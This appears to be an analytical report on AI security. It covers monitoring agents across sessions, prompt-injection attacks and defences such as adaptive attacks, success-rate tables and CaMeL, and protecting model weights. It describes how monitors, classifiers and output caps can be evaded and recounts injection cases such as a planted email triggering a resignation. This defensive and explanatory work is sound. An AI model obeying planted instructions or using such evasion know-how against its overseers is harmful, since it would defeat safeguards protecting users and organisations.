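A guard that checks one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of an agent that queries a patient list and a medication database separately, then combines the results into information it shouldn't have. They cite work by Li and colleagues in which attacks made up of individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

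A developer can review the record of the whole session, which in the customer-data theft would show that the upload went to an account outside the company. But if the review happens after the session ends, the data is already gone. The developer can instead run the review during the session, but this requires running another model over a record that keeps growing.

Yang and colleagues trained a small module that uses what an agent has learned so far to revise its reasoning just before it acts. On average across ten systems, agents with the module completed 18.2 percentage points more of the tasks that looked alarming but were permitted, and avoided 5.4 points more of the forbidden actions. This suggests that some of the tradeoff between safety and usefulness comes from agents making poor use of information they already have.

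None of this helps much if the attacker splits the work between sessions, as in the operation against 50 organisations. To connect the sessions, a company has to keep their records for a while and compare them.

### Monitoring across sessions and accounts

Anthropic wanted to keep such records for its strongest models, but many of its business customers didn't want it to. Banks, law firms and others had been using zero data retention, under which Anthropic checks each exchange and then discards it. In June 2026 the company announced that it would keep all prompts and responses for Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. The company also mentions stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring for abnormal behaviour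 over time.

Some customers with strict confidentiality rules couldn't use the models on these terms. Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026.

1. An employee or an agent at the customer's company uses Claude. The prompts and responses go into cloud storage that the customer controls, under the customer's own encryption keys, and the temporary copies elsewhere are deleted.
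2. The customer keeps the records for 30 days. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers using Mythos and Fable models still have to do this.
3. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the stored records from time to time, in scans of 15 minutes. It looks for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, or an agent breaking into systems that its user never asked it to touch.
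4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged records, but not the conversations themselves.
5. The customer's security team looks up the records, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic, which may mean responding within seven calendar days. Anthropic also gets an alert, but its staff can't read the records.

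For honest companies, this arrangement has an advantage over review by Anthropic. A bank's security team can ask the employee whether the work was authorised. If the employee was asleep when the requests came in, the team knows someone has stolen their credentials. An outside analyst reading the same conversation might see nothing wrong.

The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is the attacker. A front company, or a dishonest member of a customer's security team, would receive the alert and could report that nothing was wrong. Anthropic would know that its software had flagged something, but couldn't check that report against the conversation. It could still ask questions or close the account after repeated alerts. It also decides which customers are eligible, so the monitoring depends partly on how well it vets them.

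Monitoring can also be too slow. A customer that took the full seven days to respond could not stop an attack like the three-hour takeover in the September report. A team that acted on an alert immediately might stop it, but only if a scan happened to run early enough. Monitoring over several weeks is better suited to slow campaigns, so per-call guards and filters still have to stop fast attacks.

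Abdullahi also notes that the system excludes code-execution containers, uploaded files, batch job results and the session data of Claude Managed Agents, so customers can't assume that it covers everything an agent does. Customers who qualified for the new system also got zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from September until it was ready. During those months, Anthropic didn't keep the records for these customers that it had said effective detection requires.

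Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) adds that the company doesn't explain why it chose 30 days or disclose how much past traffic the software considers at once. If the software looks at only a short period, an attacker could escape notice by working slowly. Storing each customer's records separately may also make it harder to recognize a single attack that uses stolen accounts at several companies, unless the software can compare alerts across customers.

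The best evidence for monitoring across sessions comes from GTG-1002 and the September cases, where Anthropic's investigators could study what the attackers did and use it to improve the company's safeguards. Under the new system, the investigators can't read the conversations, and the company has promised not to train models or classifiers on them. Customers get more privacy, but Anthropic will learn less from attacks on those customers unless their security teams share what they find.

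## Can an agent be kept from obeying instructions planted in what it reads?

Developers can't yet guarantee that a model will ignore every instruction planted in an email or a web page. The best models of 2026 obey far fewer of these instructions than earlier models did, but a determined attacker can still find some that work. Limiting what a deceived agent can do is more dependable, although this also limits what the agent can do for its user.

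The user is honest in these attacks, so banning the user's account would achieve nothing. The damage can be severe. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without the user doing anything.

### Orders and data in one stream

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which programmers largely know how to prevent. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the program's own command separate from what the visitor typed, so the database can't treat the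 visitor's text as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any emails as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to treat everything between them as data, but the model only learns a tendency to do so, and nothing in the way it works enforces the boundary.

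David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Programmers can fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but he argues that they can't in a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable" deputy. He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and reducing both their number and the damage they do.

OpenAI reached much the same view two weeks later, in describing its work on the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but OpenAI still expects to make attacks harder and more expensive.

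### One per cent, a hundred times

An attacker who can keep retrying may succeed even against a model that rarely obeys planted instructions. If the model obeys 1 per cent of them, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. (In general, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p give a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n.) To bring the chance over 100 attempts down to 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut the failure rate per attempt to about 0.01 per cent.

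A model that resists one attack in a given situation will often resist similar ones, so real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan in which a single strong attack worked 4.7 per cent of the time. The attacker's success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, would have given 38 and 99 per cent. Retrying therefore helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, but it still greatly raised the chance of success in this test.

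An attacker can try many victims at once instead of retrying one, because instructions planted in one web page can affect every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and 1 per cent obey the instructions, the attacker controls about 100 agents after writing a single attack.

An attacker who targets one company's data has a harder time, because failed attempts can leave traces. David C recommends logging tool calls and investigating those that fail, since an attacker will probably need to refine the attack before it works.

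### Making the model harder to deceive

Some defences try to make the model, or a detector that works alongside it, better at recognising planted instructions. The simplest marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking takes little effort and helps somewhat. David C is much more wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

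Developers can also train the model on attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker, itself a language model, and rewarded it for finding injections that worked on the Atlas agent. The attacker could test each attack in a simulator and see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore the attacks that had worked. OpenAI also used the findings to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the prompt.

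BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that, after the update, the agent noticed the resignation email and warned the user. This shows that OpenAI could fix an attack it already knew about, but a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections overall.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one. Developers therefore need variety in the attacks they train on at least as much as they need a large number of them.

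A separate detector can check what the agent reads or what it is about to do, but false alarms are a problem. When Mou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a detector on steps from a test of planted instructions, it caught all 352 harmful steps. Its overall accuracy was 55.7 per cent, however, which means it also flagged about 540 of the 868 harmless steps. TS-Guard, their own specialised guard, flagged far fewer harmless steps.

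### When the attacker knows the defence

The steps in that test came from AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2024. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools and ordinary jobs, such as handling email, paying bills or booking travel, and hides instructions in some of the results the tools return. It measures the attack success rate, which is the share of planted tasks the agent carries out, and utility, which is the share of the user's tasks it completes. Researchers need both measures because an agent that does nothing will resist every attack.

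Many researchers tested their defences only on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

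Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo to test spotlighting and another technique that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks adapted to these defences succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both.

This is strong evidence that a defence's score against known attacks is a poor predictor of how it will perform once attackers have studied it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and tested whether the defences could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. But nobody should rely on a defence that works only until attackers study it.

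### Results for the 2026 models

Anthropic cites that study in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and most of the company's own tests let attackers refine their methods. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when both models reason before acting. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, and ten in the browser test.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
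|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes that inspected what a tool returned before the model acted on it. The browser test used Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

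The model itself has improved a lot, but attackers can still succeed by retrying. In coding, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, but those successes broke a third of the scenarios. With probes, the attacker still broke a tenth of them. The browser result is the best in the table, with none of the 129 scenarios broken, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented it as a possible solution. But that result depends on auto mode, and with so few scenarios, the true share of breakable ones could still be around 2 per cent.

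A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to deceive. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7 per cent of browser attempts against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and in 0.93 per cent of attempts against the smaller Sonnet 5. Results also vary by setting, so a single score for a whole model can hide large differences. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, attackers' success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

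Anthropic's tests are harsher than most real attacks in one way, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection if they keep trying. The coding test was more lenient in another way, because the attacker used what it had learned from practising on earlier models and had not adapted to Opus 5 itself.

Anthropic compared different companies' models using 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan had collected in a public competition. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the set of attacks was fixed, the figures don't show how well the models would resist new ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) sensibly concludes from these results that preventing prompt injection is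 impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

OpenAI's figures for a newer model support the same conclusion. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 per cent of direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads other people's text, and it means that about one in 35 indirect attempts succeeded.

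### A zero that didn't last

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then devised an attack that got the agent to run his code when the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, puts the attack's success rate at roughly 60 to 80 per cent.

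Rehberger's sample was small, so the exact rate means little. Both results can be correct, because the firm measured how auto mode handled its 720 test runs and Rehberger looked for something those tests had missed. He did not give the model a harmful instruction that it could have recognised and refused, so better recognition of planted orders might not have stopped him. Running the agent's code in an environment where it could not reach anything of value would have limited the harm.

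Independent testers have also found that resistance to prompt injection varies widely across the industry. Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model safety in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers compromised it 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, failed 94.3 per cent of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

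Attacks can succeed more often than even the low scores indicate. In *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks, the security company PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that finding, but the result is consistent with the other tests.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

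The other family of defences assumes that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model. Its basic rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If the meeting assistant can read only the calendar and send invitations only to colleagues, a planted instruction can make it send an unwanted invitation but can't make it forward confidential mail to a stranger, however persuasive the attack is.

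David C recommends a stricter version that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system, so an agent that is reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use it either.

The rule is simple, but applying it fully would make agents much less useful. An assistant would lose access to the user's calendar as soon as it opened an email from a new client asking for a meeting. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the rule's proposer admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A company could relax the rule by letting the agent keep its access to the calendar but not to contracts or payments, and accept the smaller remaining risk.

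Developers can also have the agent ask the user before it does anything serious. OpenAI's Atlas asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI also offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and Watch Mode, which keeps the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025).

Asking users to confirm actions works best when the requests are rare and mistakes are easy to see. A user will probably notice that an invoice is going to an unknown address, but is less likely to notice one wrong file among forty attachments, particularly after approving thirty harmless steps. Claude Code used to ask permission before running commands. According to Heaton, auto mode has replaced those requests by default since mid-August 2026, which spares users the interruptions but makes them depend on a classifier that an attacker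 can study.

Software can settle some routine cases before a person is involved. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed rule-based checks between agents and their tools. When a check rejected a call, the agent received an explanation and could try again, and the system alerted a person only if the agent ran out of tries. The checks rescued 19.9 per cent of failed tasks and raised false alarms in 0.5 per cent of cases. Planted instructions were only one of five kinds of difficulty in the test, and the checks mostly looked for clumsy tool use, so the result is better evidence for alerting a person only after retries fail than for the checks' ability to stop an attacker.

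### CaMeL

Least privilege gives an agent fixed permissions, but the right permissions often depend on the task. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design that determines the permissions for each request. David C describes the paper as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design.

Suppose a user says, "Send Priya the report she asked for in her last email." An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do, so a planted instruction could change its decision, whereas CaMeL decides before reading the email.

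1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: find Priya's last email, get the name of the report from it, fetch that file, look up Priya's address in the contacts and send her the file.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the name of the report, it passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a file name. The planning model doesn't see the answer.
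3. The software labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. The address came from the user's contacts. The file name came from an email, so it is untrusted, and so is the choice of file that depends on it.
4. Before the file goes out, the software checks the labels against a policy. One policy might be that a file can go only to people who already have access to it. If Priya has access, the software sends the report. If not, it stops or asks the user.

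If an attacker plants an instruction in the email to send the company's salary list to an outside address, the second model may be completely deceived, but it can't send anything. The most it can do is return "salaries" as the file name. The software would then fetch the wrong file but block it from being sent, because Priya isn't allowed to see it.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program and that no value can reach a tool in a way the policy forbids. The guarantee holds however clever the planted instruction is, if the software works correctly and the policy is right. A new attack of the kind Nasr and colleagues used might fool the second model every time without breaking the guarantee.

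The guarantee doesn't cover everything. If Priya has access to two reports, a planted instruction can still make the agent send the wrong one. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the attacker can make the summary false, because the second model writes it and no tool call breaks a rule. Somebody also has to write policies that are strict enough to prevent the theft but don't constantly interrupt the user with questions.

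Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If the user says, "Do whatever Priya asks in her email," the planning model can't write the program, because the instructions are in the text it isn't allowed to read. Open-ended work causes similar trouble. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault has to read one result before it knows what to try next.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for such strong protection, but AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short and well defined, so the drop would probably be larger on the long jobs that people now give to agents.

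Later work has tried to widen the range of tasks. A second 2025 paper, by some of the same researchers, sets out different designs for different situations. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS lists among the company's defences, also tracks where information came from. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 successor, applies the idea to agents that click through ordinary programs. The planner writes out the possible branches of the plan before the agent looks at the screen. A malicious page can't add a branch, but it may be able to steer the agent into the wrong one. The design also makes the agent a good deal less capable.

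### What developers can fix and what they can't

Only the model's developer can train it to resist planted instructions, and the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows how much such training can achieve. A developer that also sells the agent can build in detectors, separate planning from reading where the task allows, and choose safe defaults. It can also publish results that its customers can use. VentureBeat credits Anthropic with reporting attack rates separately for each setting, which other developers don't do. A bank choosing a browser agent needs the attack rate for browsers, ideally reported for several different numbers of attempts and measured by testers who adapted their attacks.

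The developer doesn't know that a law firm's agent should never send a contract outside the firm, or that a clinic's agent has no reason to open payroll files, so the firm and the clinic have to set those limits themselves. They can restrict recipients, keep the most sensitive data away from any agent that reads outside mail, and record enough of the agent's activity to notice an attack. Organizations that run their own copy of an open-weight model have more to do, because their model may obey most attackers and they may lack the detectors that a hosted service would supply.

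Users can reduce the risk by giving agents narrower instructions. OpenAI advises against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because broad instructions make it easier for planted text to influence the agent. It also suggests staying logged out wherever the task permits. This advice is reasonable, but a company shouldn't count on its staff to follow it, because people buy agents largely so that they can give broad instructions and stop paying attention.

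Some uses will remain too risky even with all of these safeguards in place. David C suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. By that standard, an agent that reads mail from strangers and can make large payments without approval would be a poor use today, however well its model scores on injection tests.

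## Can developers keep their models from being stolen?

A law firm can limit what its agent sends out, but those limits don't bind someone who runs a stolen copy of the model. Leading developers can probably protect their weights from most criminals, but probably not from a capable state that makes the theft a priority, and Anthropic admits that its protections don't extend that far. Rivals can also get much of what they want without the weights, by learning how a company trained its model or by training another model on the original's answers.

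### Thirty-eight ways in

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) devised the scale of security levels that much of this debate uses. *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on their interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Some are everyday methods, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password. Others include bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, picking up the signals that computers leak as they run, and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real organisations. Some are also cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives full remote control of a device costs $180.

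A thief needs only one route, so strengthening one defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company could encrypt its main copy of the weights, guard the building and vet its staff, and still lose the model because someone left a second copy on a poorly protected machine. In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops.

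RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and estimated how well each class could carry out each method. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes, which include criminal gangs, but feasible for states. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND warns that its estimates may be too low, partly because most operations by the best-resourced states never become public.

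### Five security levels

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
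| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few, centrally managed copies of the weights; approval by more than one person | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, allow-lists of programs, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

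At SL3, the main aim is to stop any one person from taking the weights. Staff use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and a colleague has to approve sensitive access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational practices recommends requiring a colleague's approval for all security-critical tasks, because this guards against careless administrators as well as malicious ones.

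From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software at the most sensitive points, because a state may know of many unpublished flaws. An allow-list lets a computer run only approved programs, so unlisted malware shouldn't start. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the hardware. An attacker who takes over the rest of the computer should find only encrypted weights.

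As with filters, extra layers help most when they fail independently. If they do, an attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each layer has a 1 in 4 chance of getting past two layers, 1 in 16 for four and 1 in 256 for eight. But if one administrator's password opens four of the eight layers, those four count as one, leaving five layers and raising the attacker's chance to 1 in 32.

The highest levels are less certain. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

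### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a page of text takes up a few thousand bytes. A developer can use this difference by capping the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights. The time to copy a file is its size divided by the cap. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the times are:

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave |
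|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need three months of undetected access, and the security team would have three months to notice.

The cap also limits honest use. A token of text takes about 4 bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for some 600 people or agents who each receive 50 tokens per second. A public service with 100,000 people reading answers at that speed must send out about 160 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the terabyte in 14 hours. A cap is therefore much better at protecting a model that only the company's own staff use.

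*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hardware enforce the cap on outgoing data, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. It acknowledges that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A company can reduce those outputs, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave.

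Several things can defeat a cap:

- Patience. RAND notes that most sophisticated, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and three months is well within that.
- More than one exit. If ten sites each hold a copy and each has its own 1-megabit cap, a thief inside all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in nine days.
- A smaller file. A compressed copy a quarter of the size would leave in 23 days, though the model might perform worse.
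- A disk. A terabyte fits in a pocket, so the cap has to come with guards, searches and a ban on personal devices.
- Control of the cap itself. An intruder who gains administrator rights may be able to raise a limit set in software, which is a good reason to build it into hardware.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different models.

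### Where developers stand

Nobody outside the companies knows their security levels with much confidence. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She stressed that no company had stated this publicly. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works with developers' security staff, she was well placed to judge. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. The two estimates are consistent with slow progress, but both are one person's judgement.

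In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code, and unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. None of these reports describes stolen weights, so they don't settle whether developers can keep their models from being stolen, but they involve the kinds of error a thief could use. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

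Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls on model weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, and an allow-list of programs for staff computers. People with privileged access must log in again every hour. If someone steals valid credentials and uses them from an unapproved network, the system rejects the request.

The limits on outgoing data and the allow-list resemble SL4 measures, although SL4 requires data limits to be enforced through hardware and Anthropic enforces them through the network. Anthropic claims protection only against most attackers outside governments. It excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last group covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary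 access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic has some SL4 measures but a gap at SL3, which a single number for its security level can hide.

Stein-Perlman objected to an earlier version of the exclusion because he thought it probably covered many employees, and that outsiders who can hack one of them would gain the same access. Two-person approval and the network restriction partly address this, since one stolen account shouldn't be enough, but not if the attacker controls two accounts or staff approve each other's requests without checking them.

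More broadly, he argued that companies don't plan for the attackers who matter most. The safety policies he reviewed called for only about SL3 or SL4, even for models that would greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4. OpenAI described its standard so vaguely that he couldn't tell which attackers it was meant to stop. Anthropic promised eventual protection against states, but he doubted the promise because it came without a plan. He also pointed out that a company can't easily prove its security level to its rivals, so each will suspect the others of skimping on security.

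Some evidence of a plan has appeared since then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), updated on 19 October, sets a target of July 2027 for a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. The company has also built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. But Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May, after early discussions, the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

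Anthropic used the prototypes to test how much isolation would slow the work, and gave less attention to the physical security that isolation would also need. The timing is also a concern, because Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before the hardening is due.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published the group's first draft standard in March 2026, concentrating on the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

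In their design, the developer trains and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay inside that network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Computers in an enclave run only code that the company has tested and signed. Outgoing data passes through the hardware cap, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Nobody may bring a wireless device into areas where staff handle protected information.

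Chips are one obstacle. The draft requires the processors that run the model to block access from the rest of the computer on their own and to resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on another processor for part of this, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to stop physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them now.

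Training poses another problem. Companies increasingly want to spread it across several sites, which requires moving huge amounts of data between them. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, which Thiergart and colleagues concede could make such training infeasible. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but that doesn't mean either company has adopted it. The design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. Thiergart had earlier asked whether a company could keep serving customers at all at SL5, and the arithmetic of the cap shows why that is hard.

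### Protecting internal models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a way to start without moving the whole company to a higher security level. Developers would identify internal models that are riskier than their best public model and protect those at about SL4 or higher. Some internal models are more capable than anything on sale. Others lack the usual refusals because staff need such models for testing, or have received extra training in hacking or biology to show what a misuser might achieve. Researchers also deliberately train some models to deceive or cheat so that they can study the behaviour.

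A company would first have to list its internal models, including the many variants of public ones. For each model, the company would ask what a thief could do with it, which company systems it can reach, and what harm it could do if it acted against the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a public inventory like this, organised by category. In February 2026, Anthropic had no internal model more capable than Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, and it had not evaluated the alignment of some of its specialised models.

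OpenAI already accepts part of the idea. Its policy requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached, or that it expects to reach, its "Critical" threshold. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that a company may never test some internal models against the threshold, and that others may be more dangerous than the public model without clearly reaching the threshold.

The proposal makes most sense for models that are more capable than the public ones. Fewer people use them, so a low cap on outgoing data is practical, and the company can learn how stronger security works in practice before extending it. The proposal makes less sense for a model that differs from the public one only in lacking refusals. A thief who can steal the public model's weights can remove its refusals for little money, so protecting the version without refusals more strongly would gain little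 if the public model stayed at SL3.

Isolating a company's strongest internal models is also difficult in practice, because staff and agents need them all day for research and often connect them to code and training systems. Isolating such a model is easier than isolating a public service, but it would still interrupt the company's most important work.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A rival might prefer to learn how a company built its model rather than steal the model itself. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They found 44 ways to steal these insights and defined five security levels for protecting them.

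Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. An employee can pass some of them on from memory in a short conversation. A cap on outgoing data doesn't keep insights from leaking, because a 10-kilobyte file of code would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in less than a tenth of a second. According to Thiergart, an engineer left Google with over 500 documents about its chip designs.

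Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, where each employee knows only what their work requires. If a training method has four essential components and a different team knows each one, a spy on one team can give away only one of them. At the lower levels, a company can mostly do this by extending ordinary office rules. At the two highest, it might need isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and conversation. Stein-Perlman excluded research secrets from extreme security partly to avoid such restrictions.

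Stolen insights are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs data, a lot of computing power and time to train a model. Someone with the weights can run the model right away. But insights still help with building the next model, and a state that already has the computing power may want them more than the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

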